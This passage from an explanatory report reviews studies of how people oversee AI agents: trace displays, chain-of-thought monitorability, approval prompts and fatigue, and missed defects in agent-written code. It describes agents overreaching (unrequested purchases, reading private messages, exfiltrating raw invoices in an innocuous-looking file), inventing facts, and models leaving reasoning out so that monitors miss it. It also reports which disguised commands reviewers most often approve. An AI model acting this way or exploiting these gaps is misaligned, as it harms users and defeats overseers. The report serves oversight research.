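For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Readers could click on a requirement or assumption to see the evidence for it, and each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers were wrong.

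Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report effect sizes as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how much individual results typically vary), with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The sign shows only the direction of the difference, so a negative g for time means that people were faster.

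| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

If the times follow a bell curve, a g of −0.65 means that a randomly chosen successful attempt with the new interface would be faster than one with the old interface about 68% of the time. The same calculation for accuracy, where g is 0.18, gives about 55%, and 50% would mean no difference.

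According to counts worked out from the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with the ordinary trace and 13 of 24 with the new interface. Accuracy rose only because they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. The new interface may therefore have reduced false alarms, but it didn't help this group catch more errors.

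The confidence intervals are wide because the sample was only 12 people. Each interval gives a range of true effects that would fit the data reasonably well. The range for time includes zero improvement, and the range for accuracy runs from a moderate harm to a large benefit. Catch rates were identical in the sample, but the true rates could easily differ by 25 percentage points in either direction.

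The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow. It was calculated as if the 22 missed errors came from 22 different people, but only 12 took part and some of them missed more than one. This was also one of several comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would look impressive by chance. The rise is therefore not established, though it is worth following up. It would matter most for silent defects, which are errors in finished work that the available tests don't reveal, because an overseer who feels sure has no other reason to look again.

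These small studies show that experienced users can miss errors with the evidence in front of them, and they record why those users thought they were right. Studies this small can't reliably measure how often this happens, so a company can't use them to predict what share of errors its own staff will miss. The third study may also have understated how much the two interfaces would differ in practice, because participants could use the web freely and many redid the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

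Better displays help with some tasks. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a visual trace called VibeTrace let people answer questions about 10 real coding sessions faster and more accurately than they could with the standard logs of OpenCode, a coding agent. The questions covered what the agent had done, where an error was and what had caused it. This gain in understanding is useful for debugging, but someone asked to locate an error already knows that there is one, while an overseer reading a trace before approving the work has to determine whether it contains an error at all.

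### How a reasonable process hides a wrong answer

Half the participants in the second study justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Another pointed out that the agent had visited the right website and the right page, which seemed logical.

A sensible description of a method is weaker evidence of a sensible result when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a colleague. Judging a colleague's work this way is natural and usually reliable, partly because people who can't carry out a method often can't describe it well either. Language models can describe a method well even when they carry it out badly. For example, the plan to find the ticket prices, multiply by four and compare the total with the passes is correct even in a run that invents one of the prices.

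A process that looks sensible is strong evidence of a right answer only if it is much less common in runs that end in a wrong one. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks sensible in 90% of the runs that end in a right answer and 80% of those that end in a wrong one. A reader who sees a sensible process should lower her estimate that the answer is wrong only from 50% to about 47%, though she may well feel that she has checked it. Automation bias could make her more trusting, but the process would be weak evidence even for a reader without that bias.

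Knowing the process is still useful. One participant correctly rejected an answer after seeing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, as the task required. Participants also got lost when a display separated the answer from the steps that led to it. But an outline of the process is much better at revealing a missing step than one the agent carried out badly.

Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. Nine of the 12 people in the third study went over calculations, and some of them missed an error elsewhere. Spreadsheet users seem to have the same habit. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 69% of the 16 participants double-checked an AI's calculations by hand, and 75% worried about missing errors that they would have caught by doing the work themselves. That worry is justified if they check only the arithmetic, because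 doing so won't reveal whether an input, such as a ticket price, was made up.

The green ticks had the same weakness because the researchers based them on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface still showed a tick. They chose this design deliberately, since a working product would have no other source unless something checked the agent's work independently. They suspect the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence.

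A trace of an agent's actions can't easily show what the agent didn't do. One participant could check individual facts but had to trust that the agent had searched thoroughly. Others wanted to know which sources it had skipped and why it had chosen one route over another. The new interface addressed some of this by listing assumptions and by distinguishing requirements the agent had failed to meet from those it couldn't confirm. But somebody has to decide which assumptions are worth listing. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that visitors to the Seattle Children's Museum lived in Washington and that visitors to the Seattle Aquarium didn't. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website requires visitors to tick a box to get the residents' price.

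### What practitioners can and cannot see

The Microsoft participants were trying out an unfamiliar tool for an hour. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 people who use agents in their own work, and 73.0% believed they fully understood how their agents behaved. Yet 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were taking the actions they claimed to take, so at least 41 people must have given both answers.

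The two answers may not contradict each other. One respondent understood the technical setup and still sometimes doubted that the agent was doing what it claimed. In the interviews, where people had to explain their answers instead of ticking a box, almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. They were surest about what they could observe directly, such as changed files and finished output, and much less sure how an agent decided what to do next, when it would ask for permission, or where their data went.

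The agents also became harder to follow as they did more. One interviewee found each permission prompt easy to understand but lost track of the agent once the prompts were switched off. Coding agents can start "sub-agents" to work on parts of a job in parallel, and another interviewee could not tell what these were doing or what instructions they were following. A third saw the agent's reasoning disappear from the screen as soon as the final answer arrived.

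Most respondents (62.6%) said agents were "partially or conditionally" transparent, while 27.1% said they were transparent and 8.4% said they were not. Two thirds checked the reasoning, logs or other records of a run, and slightly more reviewed the changes the agent made. But 42.1% sometimes reviewed the reasoning less thoroughly or skipped it because they were short of time, tired or overloaded with information. One interviewee felt that following the reasoning too closely turned a person from a user of AI into a maintainer of it.

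At the same time, 57.9% wanted a lasting record such as an audit log, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what an agent had accessed. I think these answers are consistent with their behavior, even though many of the same people don't read the information they already get.

A searchable log helps people investigate an accident, even if nobody reads it on an ordinary day, but it does little for the person deciding whether to approve the agent's next action. Salerno and colleagues conclude that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier, and that tools should make important information easier to find.

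### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Even a reader who studies every line of the trace depends on it reflecting how the agent actually reached its decisions. Many current models write out reasoning in ordinary language, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If an agent plans something its user wouldn't want, the plan may appear there first. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called monitoring this reasoning a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it was imperfect and might be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* later found that it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

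The outlook was still fairly good in March 2026. OpenAI's tests for *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* suggested that models were bad at deliberately shaping their written reasoning, which made it harder for them to hide anything in it.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Models with better pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, reasoned better without written steps. Later stages of training could increase their control over what they wrote. Neither ability is a perfect measure of how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

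The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from testing models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, and the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without visible working, and are better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), notes that models still struggle to keep leaving something out over very long stretches of reasoning, and that AISI gives no figures for how often they do this in ordinary use, without instructions.

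The trend may not be inevitable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a model's reasoning to retain more information about what the model will do. The method made models' behaviour easier to predict from their reasoning on three safety benchmarks, including for models whose reasoning had not been degraded beforehand. It is not yet known whether developers will use such methods on their strongest models, or whether the gains will last.

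Most of this research is about automated monitors, which can read everything a model writes. Human overseers have less information because, as Salerno and colleagues point out, an agent may not display its full chain of thought, and many people don't read the part it does display.

When less of an agent's reasoning is visible, the main effect for a human overseer is that finding nothing wrong in it is less reassuring. Suppose an agent does something it shouldn't in 2% of runs, and its written reasoning reveals this in 80% of those cases. If the overseer reads the reasoning and finds nothing wrong, the chance of a problem falls from 2% to about 0.4%. If the reasoning reveals only 40% of cases, the chance falls only to about 1.2%, though the text she reads may be identical. A suspicious sentence is still worth acting on.

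A better display can't show reasoning that the model didn't write down, and a reviewer may not be able to tell that any is missing. If a trace goes straight from reading a file to changing it, the decision may have been easy, or the model may have weighed three options without recording them.

A reviewer can often judge an agent's action without knowing the reason for it. Deleting 4,000 real customer records is wrong whatever the reason. But some actions are acceptable for one reason and not for another. For example, an agent might delete a refund test because it is a duplicate or because it is failing. In such cases, the safest course is to ignore the agent's explanation and check whether another test covers the same refunds. That takes longer than reading a one-sentence explanation, and it requires the reviewer to know the code well.

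## Whether people stop harmful actions at approval prompts

A prompt can describe a bad action plainly, but the overseer still has to decide to refuse it. Per-action approval makes refusing easy, since she only has to press "deny". In experiments from 2026, the share of bad actions that people refused ranged from about one in seven to about three in four.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

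The lowest figure comes from the largest experiment, which Anthropic described in the August 2026 article announcing auto mode, its automated reviewer, as the default. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could happen.

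The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other figures in this table are calculated from the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

With more than a thousand testers, the 95% confidence interval for the human catch rate runs from roughly 12% to 16%, so chance is a minor concern. Why the testers approved harmful actions is less clear. Deleting a folder in a test environment harms nobody, and someone paid to finish a coding exercise has little reason to protect it. The testers also had none of the private knowledge that makes asking a user worthwhile, such as the shop developer's memory of the lawyer's request. People may well be more careful with their own projects.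 However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and a clearly dangerous command should be one of the easier things to catch.

Their skill is also uncertain. The article's text calls them professional testers, while Anthropic's chart caption calls them "paid developers". The article doesn't say how much experience they had or list the commands they saw.

It also gives no false block rate for the testers or for auto mode, though auto mode's is probably low. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes tests from March 2026 in which the automated reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer.

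Anthropic sells Claude Code, designed this comparison and used the result to justify a change that lets customers run the agent for longer without interruption. This is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. A favourable design is unlikely to explain the whole 75-percentage-point gap, but the 13.6% catch rate is for these testers in this setting, and developers in general could do much better.

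### How much of it is fatigue

Approval fatigue means paying less attention to each prompt as prompts accumulate. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked dangerous commands at about the same rate throughout.

The catch rate fell by more than two thirds, but it was low to begin with. About 83% of the early group approved the dangerous command, before they had much time to get tired. If everyone had done as well as that group, the overall catch rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%. On these figures, fewer prompts or shorter sessions would not have made the testers a reliable safeguard.

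By the end, they may hardly have been telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. Claude Code's users reject 3% of all permission prompts in ordinary work, and most of those prompts are probably safe. A rate of 5% for clearly dangerous commands is not much higher. (The comparison is rough, because the users and the testers are different people.)

The decline could also exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether each tester saw the dangerous command at a random point. Someone who has answered 50 prompts may be a fast, careless worker who would have approved the command at the fifth prompt too. Assigning the command's position at random would separate the effect of fatigue from that of carelessness.

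Developers told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. The company first responded with a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where the agent can work without asking for approval, which cut prompts by 84%. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets five hundred, and warns that the second will approve a malicious request deep in the stream. But Turan's results come from a model of a reviewer who tires, so they can't show how fast real people do.

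Some informal evidence comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny an AI coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands are threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays, in which the average player missed a third of the threats. The miss rate fell over the first few commands and rose towards the end, whether players got through many commands or few. The game's author suggests that players may have rushed as time ran out. A typical play lasted only about ten decisions, so the results don't show what happens after fifty.

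### What people do with prompts in ordinary work

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which is plausible, but neither figure measures the share of harmful actions that people stop. A developer can reject a safe plan because they want the tests written first, and plans may need changing more often than commands that list the files in a folder.

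Developers also seem to step in more often to steer an agent than to prevent damage. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers can spot misunderstandings in a plan, so the 39% probably reflects a lot of steering.

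Most of the few prompts that users reject are likely harmless too. Suppose users rejected 30 prompts in every thousand, one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, and users caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did. Then only about one rejection in 220 would stop a dangerous command.

Many actions never trigger a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts. The 97% approval rate therefore describes only the prompts that remain after users have exempted whole classes of action. If users mostly exempted safe actions, the remaining prompts are riskier than average and the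 high approval rate is more worrying. But the people who still see many prompts may also be the more cautious users.

Some of the damage happens without anyone being asked to approve the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports fall into both groups. Incident reports can't be used to estimate how often users stop harmful actions, because people rarely report a deletion they prevented.

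Many developers who review their agents' code carefully still approve some agent actions without looking closely. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they did this for seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or changing the settings of a live system. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance.

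The 61% is less alarming than it sounds because it includes developers who closely check six types of action and often skip close review only for the seventh. For any single type, the share of all respondents who often skipped close review ranged from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for using the internet or connected services. Skipping close review can also be sensible for a familiar command. Respondents reported their own habits, so the survey doesn't measure how many bad actions they let through.

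Someone can read every line of code an agent writes and still miss what else it did, because a command that copies a password to another server may leave no mark on the code. One code-review habit did carry over to approval prompts, in that developers who inspected diffs less often also approved four of the riskier types of action without a close look. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

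Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many actions they approve. The survey can't show that knowing about problems made people careless, because it was taken at one moment and doesn't establish which came first. A developer who relies on a sandbox might also have good reason to approve quickly.

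### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 represented something like deleting rows from a live database. Actions with a severity of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every severity level.

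However, users chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database has good reason to keep manual approval, and has more opportunities to cause serious damage whoever reviews the commands. Users' choices could also have biased the comparison in favour of manual approval, if people saved auto mode for long, ambitious jobs. Without random assignment, we can't know which effect was larger.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, then 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions would be flagged and contain serious harm, and the ranking would reverse. These flag rates are invented, and Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones.

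The comparison has two further problems. A model graded the severity of actions, and it may miss the same harms as the automated reviewer, which is also a model. An action that the reviewer wrongly classifies as harmless could then get a low severity score too. Some harmful actions in manual sessions may also have run without a prompt, because a user's broad allow rules apply in manual mode, while auto mode sets the broadest ones aside. Part of the gap could therefore come from prompts that people had switched off, which is a weakness of manual approval but a different one from misreading a prompt.

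### When the agent does a little too much

A clearly dangerous command might alarm the person who sees it, but overreach, where the agent does more than the user asked, can look helpful.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people in the United States who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and small chores. Eleven of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

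One group of participants chose whether to allow or deny each action. For a second group, a model had sorted the actions beforehand, letting eight run automatically and passing ten to the participant. A third group set rules before the day began, choosing whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

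| | Participants | Average prompts | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Answer the prompts the model passes on | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Write standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people asked to approve or reject every action caught three fifths of the overreach and let 94.1% of the necessary actions through. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each prompt.

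The model in the second condition referred all seven overreach actions to participants, so a participant had allowed every one that went ahead. These participants did no better, even though they had eight fewer prompts to answer, spent about twelve seconds on each, and saw overreach actions in seven of the ten. The difference of about six points between the first two groups is too small to interpret with so few people, but it gives no sign that removing the harmless prompts helped.

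The rules did worst, which is surprising because a rule is supposed to settle the decision before the agent can present a tempting offer. Most of the rules only postponed the decision, since participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140, "never" for 16 and automatic permission for ten. Their assistants attempted 245 acts of overreach. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the permissive rules allowed 15. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

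The "ask" rules, which returned decisions to the user, don't alone explain the poor result. If this group had refused each kind of action as often as the people who were asked to approve every action, it would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, almost the same share as they did. But this group approved 67% of the overreach it was asked about, while the other group approved 40%.

Selection could explain part of the high approval rate. People who strongly objected to a kind of action could ban it, which left the more willing people to answer the prompts. But selection can't explain why the group blocked less overreach in total, because bans count as blocks. Perhaps people who had just written rules took each prompt as proof that the rules were working and examined it less closely. That is a guess, and Yan says the experiment can't identify the reason. It compared three complete designs,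 which differed in who wrote the rules, when people decided, and how broad each decision was.

The result seems fairly solid. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the original random assignment, but the gap was even larger among the first 94 participants, with the rules blocking 25 percentage points less than requiring approval of every action. In the full sample, this difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the rules and the model's sorting did not.

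Every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of it with no downside for the user. Only ten of 35 participants chose "never" for this category. The 23 who chose "ask" approved 17 of 23 requests to read their private messages. Choosing "ask" was still reasonable for people who didn't know beforehand what the assistant would try.

Participants in all three groups felt in control, and their ratings didn't differ reliably, even though one design let through about 50% more overreach than another. A company that asks users whether they feel in control of an agent could therefore get encouraging answers with any of these designs.

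### Why the catch rates are so far apart

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which were malicious. In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent has filled the file with the raw invoices.

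Twenty people saw a conventional prompt with a short description, and they caught 45% of the malicious requests. A second group also saw the exact details of the action and caught 57%. A third group saw all of this plus the user's original instruction and a full log, and caught 67.5%. The last group had the same facts as the third, but its display combined them into a statement of what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows. This group caught 76%, though the improvement over the third group could be due to chance. As people saw more, the share of legitimate requests they blocked also rose, from 8% to 14%. The typical decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the last display.

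Here are the results side by side, from the lowest catch rate to the highest.

| | Bad share of prompts | Prompts per person | Bad actions blocked | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers in a coding session | One prompt per session | Varied, some over 50 | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Volunteers with a plain prompt | 50% | 12 | 45% | 8% |
| Non-programmers approving every action | 39% | 18 | 60% | 6% |
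| Players of the browser game | About 34% | About 10 | About 66% | No overall figure |
| Volunteers with a statement of consequences | 50% | 12 | 76% | 14% |

The most obvious difference between the first row and the others is how common threats are. When a third of the commands are threats, a player who reads carefully finds one within seconds, but when there is only one in a whole session, nearly all careful reading turns up nothing. People also tend to miss rare targets even when they are trying to find them. Real work is closer to the first row, and its threats may be even rarer.

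Participants also received very different warnings. The game announces that some commands are threats. Hossain and colleagues gave people the role of a reviewer. Yan told participants to act as if they were supervising a new assistant, and first asked them whether it should buy things or read messages without being told to, which nearly gave away the test. Anthropic's testers got no such hint. A warning about the task at hand may work quite differently from general knowledge that agents can be dangerous. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, such knowledge was not associated with closer review.

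The wording of a command had a large effect in the game, and many players seem to have reacted to how alarming it looked. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, but 35.0% of those that went outside the task, for instance by reading stored passwords. The threat they missed most was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". 64.7% approved it, although the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside server. Yet 45% of players blocked a harmless command that deletes old build files, presumably because it begins with "rm -rf", which programmers know can be dangerous.

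Most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, according to Wang, Li and Tian's *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), so people have little else to judge by. But wording is unlikely to explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly, since the commands they saw were clearly dangerous and the game's players caught most commands of that kind. It is more likely that the testers did badly because dangerous commands were rare and they weren't warned.

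The number of prompts per person varied from about ten to more than fifty. This variation probably explains only a small part of the gap, because the paid testers caught just 17% even early in their sessions.

Finally, the experiments differ in which actions they count as bad. When Yan's assistant wanted to call the airport to confirm a flight, 30 of the 34 people who approved every action allowed it. Only seven let it announce their trip publicly. The call was overreach because nobody had asked for it, but it is hard to consider those 30 approvals mistakes. Excluding the call, this group's catch rate would be 68% instead of 60%. But participants who wrote rules approved 24 of the 56 requests they received for things they had earlier said the assistant should never do.

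Reviewers also disagree about which actions are dangerous. In Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity*, several people judged whether each of 125 agent actions was risky. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With this much disagreement, reviewers could not catch close to 100% of the risky actions, whoever decided which ones were risky, unless they blocked nearly everything doubtful.

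These explanations are informed guesses about how the experiments differ. Only Hossain and colleagues changed what a prompt showed while keeping the requests the same, and no experiment varied only prevalence or only warnings. The table therefore can't show that non-programmers are better reviewers than paid testers, or that a warning would raise the catch rate from 13.6% to 60%. Auto mode faced only the commands in the first row, so its 89% can't be compared directly with the catch rates in the other rows.

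Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to valuable live systems. The reviewer would be an expert who knows the system, expects trouble and has a lot to lose. None of these experiments tested anyone in that position, though that comparison would be the most useful one for a company with such a system.

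## Whether people find errors in an agent's finished work

An overseer who waits for the finished work has some advantages over one who answers approval prompts. She has the result itself instead of a one-line description of an action. She can run it, compare it with what she asked for and take as long as she needs. If the work has no effect until she accepts it, she can still prevent any harm the work itself would do.

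However, the result records only part of what the agent did. Suppose the online shop's agent tests its refund fix on real orders. It uploads a file of orders to a public conversion website, downloads the converted version and deletes both copies from the developer's computer. The diff contains a correct tax formula and a sensible new test. The developer is right to approve every line, but her customers' addresses are now on a third party's server. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that even a careful code reviewer may not have looked closely at the upload.

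She can also miss errors in the result itself. Silent defects are the hardest to find, because the code runs, the tests pass and she sees no reason to look further.

### Thirty-six programmers and six small tasks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted silent defects in a coding agent's work and recorded how often people fixed them. The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks in which the agent wrote a single function. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two, and failed visibly in two.

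Participants couldn't hand in a function until it passed hidden checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Code with a silent defect passed them, but code with a visible failure didn't, and in that case a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, reopen the task description and question the agent.

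The developers resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, or 39%. After each task they rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that their solution met every requirement, and they answered 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had not resolved the defect. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved it (4.30 against 4.12 in the first half of the session, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second), so a manager would learn very little from asking developers how sure they are.

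Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work was more informative. They gave themselves an average of 4.14 out of 5 when they resolved the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and their ratings were 0.93 points higher on average for the one they resolved. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings didn't check more than people who gave themselves low ones. A developer may therefore be able to use the ratings to decide which of her own reviews to repeat, but a manager can't use them to decide which developers to trust.

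### A refund that disappears

One task, BILLING, required a function that combines approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges into a total for each member. The silent defect was that the code ignored refunds, as if they were cancellations, instead of subtracting them. The table uses invented amounts to show what three possible tests would reveal.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
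|---|---|---|
| A $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a cancelled $15 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

The second test is reasonable, since the function has to handle cancellations, but it gives the same result whether or not the code is faulty. Asking the agent to "check the code" may not help either. A participant who tests a refund still has to notice that $40 is wrong, correct the code and test it again. She can instead find the mistake by reading the code.

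Nine of the 12 people who had this defect resolved it, which made it the easiest of the six.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BILLING | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |
| TAGS | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| WAITLIST | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
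| EQUIPMENT | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| ATTENDANCE | Drops members from a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| CONFLICTS | Merges back-to-back classes in the same room | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |

The defect in CONFLICTS was a "less than or equal to" sign where the code needed "less than", so a class that ended at ten and another that began at ten were merged into one long class. People probably found the refund error more easily because the task mentions refunds, which suggests a test, whereas they had to think of testing back-to-back classes themselves. The rates for the six defects varied so widely that the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and six like CONFLICTS would have given a rate below 10%.

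Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect and testing again. Time also varied by task, with people spending the least on BILLING and the second most on CONFLICTS, after TAGS. The experiment therefore can't show that making everyone spend ten minutes would have raised the catch rate.

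### Where the checking stopped

Few of the failures came from people who did no checking at all. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the compulsory checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
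| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it successfully | 4 |
| Resolved it after a relevant test | 26 |
| Resolved it another way | 2 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. When participants did produce evidence of the defect, such as a $40 total next to a $40 refund, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases.

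Reviewers who found the defect spent about 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Some of the successful reviewers were presumably reading or thinking during that time, though the logs don't show this. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished the two groups.

### Skill, feedback and warnings

Participants who rated their Python skills higher resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages mean little, but the overall trend was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents showed no such association. This may be because people who hand work to agents every day get very little practice at finding mistakes.

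People also improved during the session, resolving 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second. Between rounds they learned which of their first three solutions had really worked, and one participant said that an unexpected failure made them suspect a trap. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks more often led them to the defect. Some of the improvement could be ordinary practice. It also depended on feedback about missed bugs that developers rarely get.

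A visible failure might also make people briefly more alert. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues say this suggests the effect but doesn't prove it.

That caution is justified, partly because the 11 cases came from only six people. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure resolved 39%, so if the warning had only worn off, the rate should have fallen to about 39%, not 9%. Something else, perhaps chance, probably lowered that group's rate. The paper also reports that participants resolved 40% of all 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which makes 14, not 13, and one more success among the 11 cases would double that group's rate.

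This experiment differed from real work in ways that could make people either more or less likely to check the code. Two thirds of the tasks started with faulty code, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than most developers have. On the other hand, the functions were short, and a mistake such as a class missing from a made-up timetable would harm no one. One participant said they would have checked more if the task had been serious.

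### Who looks at agents' code in real projects

How many defects reviewers find in real projects depends first on whether anyone reviews the code. Software projects usually receive changes as pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people can discuss before someone merges them into the project. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from the same open-source projects over the same period and counted how many got no recorded comment or review from any person other than the submitter. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

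| Who submitted the change | Merged changes | No comment or review from another person |
|---|---|---|
| A person, without a known agent | 140,042 | 19.8% |
| A person working with an agent | 19,263 | 79.0% |
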